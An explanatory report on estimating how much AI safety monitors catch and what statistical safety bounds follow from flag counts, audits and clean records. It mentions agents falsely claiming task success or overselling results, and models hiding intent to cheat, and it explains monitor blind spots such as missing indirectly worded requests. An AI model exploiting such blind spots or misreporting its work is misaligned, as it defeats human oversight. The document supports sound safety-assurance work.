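# Estimating how much an AI monitor catches, and what safety bounds follow, when traffic, attacks and models change

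## What a monitor-based safety claim has to estimate

Companies that run large AI systems use monitors to flag user requests and system actions that look harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleting files it should not touch. A monitor can be a model, a rule or a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the system's internal activity rather than its text. No monitor catches everything, so developers and outside reviewers want to know how much a monitor catches, how much it misses, and whether figures measured this month will still hold next month. Their methods come from statistics, the engineering of safety-critical systems such as aircraft, and recent experimental research on monitors for language models.

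### Scores, thresholds and flags

A monitor gives each session, meaning one conversation or one agent run, a score for how suspicious it looks. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every session whose score passes it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents their own staff use. A separate model reviews transcripts afterwards and flags the suspicious ones, and people then read those and decide what to do. Other monitors work live. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies one that updates its score as the model writes and raises the alarm at the first step that crosses the threshold.

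A monitor's score only approximates whether a session is harmful, so the monitor can miss harmful sessions and flag harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful sessions (those the monitor is meant to flag) that it does flag. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for monitors, defines the miss rate as FN/(TP + FN), where FN is the number of harmful sessions the monitor passed and TP is the number it caught. Harmless sessions count only toward the false alarm rate, which is the share of them that the monitor flags.

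The threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, so a catch rate means little without its threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that claim to have finished a task they failed. The same detector caught 72% of these false claims when its threshold was set to flag 10% of runs, and 51% when it was set to flag 5%.

A safety claim also has to estimate the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are harmful. When the base rate is tiny, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million sessions then yield about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real catches. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful agent behaviour, discusses this problem as the base-rate fallacy.

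### Why a safety case leans on monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed. AI developers are only starting to use safety cases. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's training guidelines called them an "aspirational north star." Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

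Every model update, retraining run or new tool can alter an AI system's risk and so invalidate earlier evidence, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims. It asked for such arguments to state their limits, including the model version they cover and the events that force a reassessment. The reviewers warned that without these limits, even a well-built case weakens without anyone noticing. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to AI safety cases that justify a release by testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong. In aviation, by contrast, the safety argument starts with the design and continues until the aircraft leaves service.

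Tests before release also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and concluded that testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to roll back. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

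Monitoring is attractive here because it keeps running after release, on real traffic, with whatever model is in service. But the monitor may no longer perform as well as it did when it was measured. OpenAI's November post explains that monitoring depends on how "monitorable" the model is, and that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. A developer who replaces the model can therefore invalidate the measured catch rate without changing the monitor.

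*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches a numerical claim that a hypothetical developer keeps the expected harm from misuse below a set threshold. The developer needs up to a month, a figure the paper calls arbitrary, to fix a weakened safeguard, so it has to bound the risk a month ahead. The argument depends on demanding premises, among them that the test requests resemble those of real misusers and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

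Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an aviation safety indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, such as no more than one aircraft running off the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. A ceiling on missed harmful events per month has the same three parts. Missed events are harder to count, though, because by definition they raised no alarm, whereas people notice when an aircraft leaves the runway.

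### The basic equation

The quantity to bound follows from three others:

**expected missed harmful events = sessions × base rate × (1 − catch rate)**

or, in symbols, *M* = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*). Multiplying sessions by the base rate gives the expected number of harmful events, and the last factor keeps the share that the monitor misses. "Expected" means an average over many such months; the count in any single month scatters around it.

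The developer can read *N* off its logs, count the flags and, once people have reviewed them, count the harmful events among them. It cannot observe *b* or *c* directly, because both depend on how many harmful events are in the sessions that weren't flagged. The reviewed flags only let it estimate the product *b* × *c*, since the expected number of harmful events caught is *N* × *b* × *c*. If reviewers confirm 80 harmful events in a month, that is equally consistent with 100 events and a catch rate of 80%, which leaves 20 missed, and with 800 events and a catch rate of 10%, which leaves 720 missed.

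Some reassuring statistics are therefore not very informative. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI replies that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases, because the catch rate on the rest is still unknown. GovAI also notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks (harmful transcripts made on purpose), but not how often those transcripts survive later filters and reach a person. If a later filter discards a flagged attack, the attack escapes just as it would if the monitor had missed it.

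The base rate of common misbehaviour can be estimated from real traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used detailed AI judges on 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts to find out how often agents did things like overselling their success. The same sample would be nearly useless for estimating the rate of an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, because it would contain fewer than 0.1 such events on average. Researchers without a measured base rate sometimes borrow one. *PreAct-Bench* assumes 8%, a figure for malicious user queries, and acknowledges in a footnote that this is only the closest available proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. Developers can also look for misses directly by auditing a sample of unflagged sessions. OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of what its first-layer probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans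 To Stop AI Agents*.

### Four changes that move different terms

The changes after measurement that people call "drift" affect the equation in different ways. For example, a million sessions with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would contain 100 harmful events. If 80 of these are bluntly worded requests, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 20 are indirect requests, of which it catches 40%, the overall catch rate is 80%.

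| What changes | Sessions | Base rate | Catch rate | Harmful events caught | Harmful events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless traffic doubles | about 2 million | about 1 in 20,000 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Base rate doubles, same mix | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| Half the harmful events are now indirect | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 65% | 65 | 35 |
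| A new model replaces the old one | 1 million | may change | may change | may change | may change |

**Ordinary traffic.** More harmless sessions raise *N* and lower *b* in proportion, so the expected number missed doesn't change. A different mix of harmless sessions, such as an influx of chemistry students, changes the false alarm rate, which is not in the equation. But if reviewers can read only a fixed number of flagged sessions, growing traffic forces the developer to raise the threshold, which lowers the catch rate. The catch rate of the detector for false claims of success fell by 21 percentage points when its flag rate halved.

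When the **base rate** of harmful events doubles but the kinds of events stay the same, the monitor misses twice as many. Its catch rate doesn't change, because that rate is the share of harmful events it catches. A developer can therefore report the same 80% catch rate while twice as much harm gets through.

**The mix of harmful events.** An overall catch rate is an average over kinds of event, weighted by how often each occurs. If the weights shift, the average can change even if the monitor performs exactly as before on every kind. The table's mix row is the most misleading one for anyone who watches only the flags, because confirmed harmful events fall from 80 to 65, which looks like an improvement, while missed ones rise from 20 to 35.

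The split between blunt and indirect requests reflects an observed weakness in monitors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested did worst on the harmful requests that the model would answer, because both model and monitor rely on blunt wording as a sign of harm. Combining several monitors helped little because they missed the same kind of request. Attackers who learn this will reword their requests. Clymer and colleagues likewise expect safeguards to become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows, and a growing pool probably both raises the base rate and changes the mix of requests.

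**The model.** Replacing the model can change *b* and *c* at once. The new model may misbehave unprompted more or less often. It may answer requests that its predecessor refused, which changes the harm that the monitor has to catch. It may also show less of its reasoning, so that the same misconduct gets a lower score. Filling in that row of the table from the old model's figures therefore requires an argument about what the two models have in common.

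### What a confidence bound means

A measured catch rate comes from a sample, and a different sample could have given a different rate. A confidence bound accounts for this variation. It is a limit computed by a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, gives a wrong limit in at most a stated share of repeated uses. For example, a developer might report with 95% confidence that its monitor misses at most 30% of harmful events. If many developers each drew their own labelled sample and used the same procedure, no more than about 5 in 100 would report a limit below their monitor's true miss rate. A developer could not tell from its own data whether its limit was one of the wrong ones.

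Schirmer and colleagues state this precisely for choosing a threshold. Their stronger guarantee keeps the true error rate below the target for all but a small share, δ, of possible calibration sets (the labelled sessions used to choose the threshold). Setting δ to 5% gives 95% confidence. A weaker guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may have a true error rate above the target.

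Allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate can substantially raise the expected number of misses. The 72% catch rate for false claims of success had a 95% interval from 63% to 80%. A cautious developer would use 63% in the equation, which raises the miss rate from 28% to 37% and increases the expected number of misses by about a third.

None of this gives the probability that the system is safe. Calculating that would require assuming, before seeing the data, how likely each miss rate was, and the procedure makes no such assumption. The 95% also depends on the procedure's own assumptions being true. Schirmer and colleagues assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling calibration and future sessions together would not change their joint distribution. If attackers change their methods the week after calibration, the limit can fail far more often than 1 time in 20. Even a valid limit may be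 too high to accept. Whether missing 30% is tolerable depends on how many harmful events there are and how much harm each one causes.

### An invented deployment

Suppose a hypothetical general assistant that also runs as an agent handles 10 million sessions a month. Its monitor flags 10,000 of them, and people review every flagged session. They find 40 harmful events, and we assume their verdicts are correct. Nobody has looked at the other 9,990,000 sessions, so the 40 could be nearly all of the month's harmful events or a small fraction of them.

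## What few or no observed events can prove

Reviewers read only the invented assistant's flagged sessions, where they found 40 harmful events. In an easier case, someone checks every session, makes no mistakes and finds nothing harmful. That record puts an upper limit on the base rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a rare event can fail to turn up by luck.

### No events in *n* sessions

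Suppose each session is harmful with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. One session is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean sessions the exact bound is 2.95%, and the rule gives 3%. After 10 million clean sessions the bound is 3 in 10 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

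In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

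The 275 million miles are a minimum. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. To have a 75% chance, the fleet would need a true death rate about a tenth of the human rate. Showing a modest improvement would take even more miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing it at 95% confidence, and 11 billion miles would raise that chance to 80%.

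Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive this far before releasing their cars, but a commercial fleet can do so after release. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports 270 million autonomous miles. That total would nearly support the RAND claim if no death had occurred, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Outcomes more common than deaths are easier to measure. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles.

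An AI service with millions of users accumulates sessions much faster than a car fleet accumulates miles or deaths, but it also exposes more people to any harmful events that remain. If a service handles *n* sessions in a clean month, meaning one with no observed harmful events, and *n* more the next month, the ceiling on expected harmful events in that second month is *n* × 3/*n* = 3, regardless of traffic volume. Lowering that ceiling to 0.1 would take 30 clean months at the same volume, with no changes to the system or its users throughout.

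### A handful of events

If the checker finds *k* harmful sessions, the bound becomes the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer would turn up 5% of the time. The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible count, so the bound solves

**Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k***

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sessions out of *n*. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. When *k* is zero, the sum has only one term and the equation reduces to the one above. Because counts come in whole numbers, the procedure usually errs in somewhat fewer than 5% of uses.

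With many sessions and a small *p*, the calculation depends almost entirely on the expected number of events, μ = *n* × *p*. The simpler Poisson formula then replaces the binomial one:

**e^(−μ) × Σ μ^*i* / *i*! = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k***

The solution is a ceiling on the expected number of events, and dividing it by *n* gives a ceiling on the rate.

| Harmful events found | 95% ceiling on the expected number | Ceiling divided by number found |
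|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 52.1 | 1.3 |

The two methods differ little even in small samples. If a reviewer reads 100 sessions and finds 2 harmful ones, the Clopper–Pearson ceiling is 6.2% and the Poisson ceiling is 6.3%.

The bell-curve method, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed count, fails when counts are small. With no events it gives a ceiling of zero, as if any clean record proved perfect safety. With three events it gives 5.8 instead of 7.8. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry models for relying on this method. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is unaffected because it comes from the binomial formula. Kalra and Paddock, who produced that figure, recommend the bell curve only where they expect more than 30 failures.

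For the invented assistant, the 40 confirmed events put a 95% ceiling of 52.1 on the expected number of harmful events the monitor catches in such a month. That expected number is *N* × *b* × *c*, the number of sessions multiplied by the base rate and the catch rate. The ceiling alone does not limit how many events the monitor missed.

### Sessions that come in clusters

These formulas assume sessions are independent, but one user may start a hundred conversations, and one agent run may launch dozens of smaller runs that inherit the same mistaken instruction. If the first few sessions in such a group are harmless, the rest probably are too, so observing them adds little evidence.

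Suppose 10 million clean sessions came from 100,000 users, with 100 sessions each. In the extreme case, each user is harmful either in every session or in none. The developer has then effectively observed 100,000 users, so the ceiling is 3 in 100,000. Treating the sessions as independent would give a ceiling of 3 in 10 million, which is 100 times too low.

For less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of sessions by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how similar one user's sessions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 sessions per user and ρ = 0.1, 10 million sessions carry roughly as much information as 917,000 independent ones. This correction is only a rough guide for very rare events.

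We cannot estimate ρ for harmful events from a record that contains none. The cautious approach is to count users, or whichever larger unit is plausibly independent, and assume the worst about how many harmful sessions one unit could produce.

Clustering also weakens bounds from small counts. If the assistant's 40 confirmed events came from 40 unrelated users, the ceiling on expected catches is 52. If they came from four users with ten events each, the independent count is 4, and the Poisson ceiling is 9.2 users, or about 92 events. The monthly total would also vary more, because each new user of this kind adds ten events.

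Software engineers face the same difficulty when their tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develop reliability claims that don't require independent tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) report, based on research of this kind, that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

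### How little failure-free operation proves

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of failure-free records decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single test copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

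Even that test would be weak, because if it stopped at the first failure, software ten times worse than required would pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures fixes this, but would take 342 years with 10,000 copies running. Testing faster than real time helps in principle, but Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. AI developers have the same problem, since they can replay stored sessions quickly but still have to find out which ones were harmful.

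Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by combining several programs. If three teams write separate versions that each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together, its failure rate would be about 3 in a trillion if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify independence without testing for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer with two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful events therefore can't multiply the rates to claim a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, especially as monitors tend to miss the same kinds of request.

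In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to find the probability that a system will keep working, which a confidence bound doesn't provide. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand) and updates it on the evidence. They showed that, for an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours.

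When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds that an equally long future period will be clean. If traffic is steady, one clean month of sessions gives a 50% chance that the next month is clean and a 1 in 13 chance that the next twelve all are. An observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also consider an observer with prior beliefs. In their example, the observer has seen a system run for only a thousand hours and wants to be 50% confident that it will run for a million. The observer can reach 50% only by having started at 46%, so the test adds just four percentage points.

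Fixing faults as they cause failures makes little difference. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers fixed a fault after every failure. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and about 70 times after 130. Frequent faults show up early, so those that remain are rare and each repair improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

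They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody needs to make an extremely strong claim about the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its record. About 30,000 independent demands without failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Any further protection has to come from a second, separate safety mechanism.

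### What a defensible prior belief adds

An assessor who wants to claim more than the record supports must bring evidence from elsewhere, such as the design of the system or experience with similar ones. Ordinary Bayesian statistics then requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one in full. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs the assessor is willing to defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the assessor's claim the least support.

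Suppose the assessor wants to claim that *p* is at most *B*, and can defend a probability θ that *p* is at most some smaller value ε. The worst prior puts all of θ at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *B*, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After *n* clean sessions, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

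**[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − *B*)]^*n***

For small rates, the second factor is about e^(*n*(*B* − ε)). 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the record only has to multiply those odds by about 2.1. That takes *n* = 0.75/(*B* − ε) clean sessions. When ε is far below *B*, this is a quarter of the 3/*B* sessions that the rule of three requires.

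*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to RAND's problem and reported an example in which 69 million miles without a death replaced the 275 million. The formula above gives the same 69 million for an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The reduction comes entirely from this prior belief. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence must multiply even odds by 19 to reach 95%, which takes about 2.9/(*B* − ε) sessions, nearly the same number as under the rule of three.

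The same approach works for predictions. Salako and Muhammad derived the lowest probability, given the assessor's stated beliefs, that a system will handle the next *m* demands without failure. After a clean record, the worst prior puts the assessor's doubts on a failure rate low enough to have produced no failures so far but high enough to cause them later, because the record has already made very high rates implausible.

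If an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is effectively zero and then sees *n* clean sessions, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a probability of at least 97.4% that the next *n* will also be clean, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. Salako and Muhammad caution that such a result is conservative only for the claim it was derived for, because a different claim about the same system has a different worst-case prior.

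One researcher behind the 69-million-mile analysis defends the approach in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He argues that RAND's calculation uses only a car's mileage, although nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. He also complains that people still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence." The method does not protect against an assessor who overstates θ.

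An AI developer would probably struggle to justify a figure of 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered one possible basis for it, a development process that has always succeeded before. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees *s* successes in *s* attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2). Eight successes give exactly 90%. But someone must have verified that each of the eight systems met the target, and the new system must resemble them closely enough to count as another draw from the same group. Neither is easy to show when the target is a failure rate of one in millions and each model differs from the last.

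### No alerts does not mean no events

The bounds so far assume that the checker recognises every harmful event, but a monitor misses some. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of complete agent runs) from its internal coding agents without a single alert at the highest severity. Because the zero is a count of alerts, the rule of three, with *n* taken as 10 million, only bounds the rate of such alerts at 3 in 10 million trajectories. The share of trajectories that contained an event of that severity could be higher.

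If a trajectory contains such an event with probability *p* and the monitor catches a share *c* of these events, then a trajectory produces a correct alert with probability *p* × *c*. No alerts in *n* trajectories therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that *p* × *c* is at most 3/*n*. To get a ceiling on *p*, the developer needs a floor *r* below which the catch rate does not fall. Then

***p* ≤ 3 / (*n* × *r*)**

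A developer can establish such a floor by auditing unflagged traffic or running test attacks, which the next two sections cover. The ceilings for 10 million trajectories without an alert are as follows.

| Proven floor on the catch rate | Ceiling on the event rate | Ceiling on expected events per 10 million | Ceiling on expected missed events per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 | 0 |
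| 50% | 6 in 10 million | 6 | 3 |
| 5% | 6 in a million | 60 | 57 |
| None | None | None | None |

Without a floor on the monitor's catch rate, there is no bound, because a monitor that catches nothing produces no correct alerts however many events occur. Thirty million trajectories would cut each numerical ceiling to a third, but the last row would still have no bound.

The catch rate in this calculation is also stricter than the usual one because it counts only events that the monitor both flags and grades at the highest severity. If the monitor flags a catastrophic action but grades it as moderate, the count of top-severity alerts stays at zero. A lower bound on how often the monitor flags harmful sessions at any severity would therefore be too generous here.

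The absence of alerts may be a reason to doubt that the catch rate is high. If OpenAI counted alerts before people removed the false ones, its monitor raised no false alarm at the highest severity in tens of millions of runs, which suggests a very strict threshold. A stricter threshold usually means more misses, as it did for the detector of false claims of success. OpenAI's monitor may be much better than that detector at separating harmful from harmless runs, but we can't infer this from the absence of alerts. The runs also come from the staff of one company, so they are probably clustered, which makes the effective *n* smaller than the reported total.

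The same reasoning applies to the invented assistant, whose monitor caught 40 confirmed events. That count puts an upper bound of 52.1 on expected catches. If the catch rate is at least *r*, expected misses are at most 52.1 × (1 − *r*)/*r*. Proving a catch rate of at least 80% would limit them to 13 a month, at least 50% to 52, and at least 10% to 469. Nobody has yet measured the assistant's catch rate, so its missed events have no upper bound.

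## Auditing the traffic that was not flagged

The invented assistant's 9,990,000 unflagged sessions may contain harmful events beyond the 40 that reviewers confirmed. To estimate how many, the developer has to audit those sessions by drawing a sample, having people or a stronger model read it, and scaling up what they find. Lawyers and search engineers have long done the same with large document collections. They call it recall estimation, where "recall" means the catch rate.

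### A clean random sample

Suppose the developer picks 3,000 unflagged sessions at random and the auditors find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 1,000 unflagged sessions is harmful, at 95% confidence. The monitor could therefore still have missed about 9,970 harmful events among the 9,990,000 unflagged sessions. With the 40 events it caught, the total would be about 10,010, so the audit shows only that the catch rate is at least about 0.4%.

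A random audit, unlike a clean operating record, is not weaker evidence when sessions come in clusters. Because the auditor draws at random from a fixed list, the ceiling on harmful sessions in that list holds however they cluster. The ceiling doesn't cover next month's sessions, which weren't on the list.

The ceiling on missed events depends on the share of unflagged sessions that the auditors read. If they read a random share *f* and find nothing, the monitor missed at most about 3/*f* events, however much traffic there is. OpenAI reviews a random 5% of what its first-layer probes don't flag. If the same review of the invented assistant's traffic found nothing, the ceiling would be about 60 missed events and the catch rate would be at least 40%. These bounds assume that the auditors recognise every harmful session they read.

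To prove a catch rate of at least 80%, the developer must show that the monitor missed no more than 10 events. Setting 3/*f* equal to 10 gives *f* = 30%, or 3 million sessions. An exact calculation gives a smaller sample, because auditors never read the same session twice. If 11 harmful sessions remained, a sample of share *f* would contain none of them with probability (1 − *f*)^11, which falls to 5% when *f* is 24%, or 2.4 million sessions. At two minutes each, reading them would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people.

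Even then, the audit must find no harmful sessions. If it finds even one, the developer needs a sample of about 3.6 million sessions. A monitor whose true catch rate is exactly 80% has about a 1 in 15 chance of passing the smaller audit. A monitor that missed only two events, for a catch rate of 95%, has a 58% chance.

### Why the estimated catch rate runs high

When there are too many flagged sessions to read, auditors sample those as well. Let *N*₁ be the number of flagged sessions and *N*₀ the number of unflagged ones. Auditors read *n*₁ and *n*₀ of them and find *r*₁ and *r*₀ harmful. The estimated numbers of harmful events caught and missed are

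***R*₁ = *N*₁ × *r*₁ / *n*₁ and *R*₀ = *N*₀ × *r*₀ / *n*₀**

and the estimated catch rate is

***R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₀)**

Both counts are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples, but their ratio is biased. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. The true recall is 25%, but if auditors sample 100 documents from each group, their estimates of recall average 31%.

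The bias arises because underestimating the misses changes the estimate more than overestimating them by the same amount. Suppose the auditors find the expected 50 relevant documents in the first sample. Finding the expected 3 in the second sample gives the correct estimate of 25%. Finding two more lowers the estimate to 17%, but finding two fewer raises it to 50%. About one in twenty second samples contains no relevant documents, which makes the estimate 100%.

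Webber found that the bias grows as the missed documents become rarer and the sample smaller, and a developer auditing for rare harm faces both conditions. He also points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only the point estimate have a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample, because it lowers the risk of finding a miss. A developer that audits 100 unflagged sessions for rare harm will almost certainly find no misses, and can then report that its monitor caught everything.

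The common method of calculating an interval also fails to expose this. It assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, and it was used for the official results of the legal search trials at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. In Webber's simulations of legal searches through 500,000 to 50 million documents, these 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average, and much less often in some cases. When the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. For one TREC team, the method gave an upper limit of 107%. A standard repair for simple proportions, adding two imaginary relevant documents and two imaginary irrelevant ones to each sample, lowered the average from 86% to 83%.

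Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts as if the auditors had already seen half a relevant and half an irrelevant document in each group, then uses the real samples to assign a probability to every possible number of relevant documents in that group. A computer draws one number from each group's distribution, calculates the recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The interval is the range left after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. These intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average, but they were wide. The team with the impossible upper limit had an estimated recall of 78%, with an interval from 45% to 93%.

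A safety claim needs an even stricter method, because the 95% coverage of these intervals is an average over many search problems and may be lower on a particular one. For the 3,000 clean sessions, a one-sided version of Webber's method would give an upper bound of about 6,400 missed events, while the exact method gives 9,970. Webber says that anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum coverage should use an exact method.

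### Reading the suspicious sessions more often

When auditors pick sessions at random, nearly all the sessions they read are obviously harmless. The monitor has already scored every session, and those just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with scores near zero. Auditors can therefore sample higher-scoring sessions more often. They don't need to trust the scores to do this, provided they correct for the sessions' unequal chances of being selected.

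In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the unflagged sessions into groups, called strata, by score. Auditors draw a random sample from each stratum and scale it up separately:

***R*₀ = Σ *N*ₛ × *r*ₛ / *n*ₛ, summing over the strata *s***

where *N*ₛ is the size of the stratum, *n*ₛ the number read and *r*ₛ the number found harmful. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because the auditors decide which sessions are harmful and the scores only decide which ones they read. Its variance, which measures how far it scatters from sample to sample, is approximately

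**Σ *N*ₛ² × *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) / *n*ₛ**

where *p*ₛ is the share of the stratum that is harmful. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when *n*ₛ is proportional to *N*ₛ × √(*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)). Large strata and strata with a real mix of harmful and harmless sessions deserve more labels. Nobody knows *p*ₛ beforehand, so auditors usually read a small pilot sample first.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on content moderation, where European law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated systems. They built a crude keyword filter for 1.7 million comments. It was about 95% accurate, because most comments are harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Of the comments it did not remove, 4.1% were toxic. The researchers then measured how many unremoved comments an auditor must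 label to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value.

Stratification saved up to half the work when a good language model sorted the comments and a pilot sample guided the allocation of labels. Poor choices, such as creating so many strata that the pilot samples used up the labels, saved nothing.

Harm in the invented assistant's traffic would be much rarer. Estimating a small share *p* to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96/*p* random labels. When *p* is 4.1%, that is a little over 2,200 labels. If the monitor missed 20 events in 9,990,000 sessions, the audit would need about 48 million labels, nearly five times the number of sessions, and even halving that would not make it practical.

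Importance sampling dispenses with strata and gives every session its own chance of selection. On each draw, the auditor picks session *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and a harmful session then counts as 1/*q*ᵢ events:

***R*₀ = (1/*n*) × Σ *z*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ, summing over the *n* sessions drawn**

where *z*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one. If the auditor draws a session ten times as often as another, it counts for a tenth as much when it proves harmful, so the estimate stays unbiased. For unflagged sessions, the most efficient choice makes *q*ᵢ proportional to the square root of the probability that the session is harmful.

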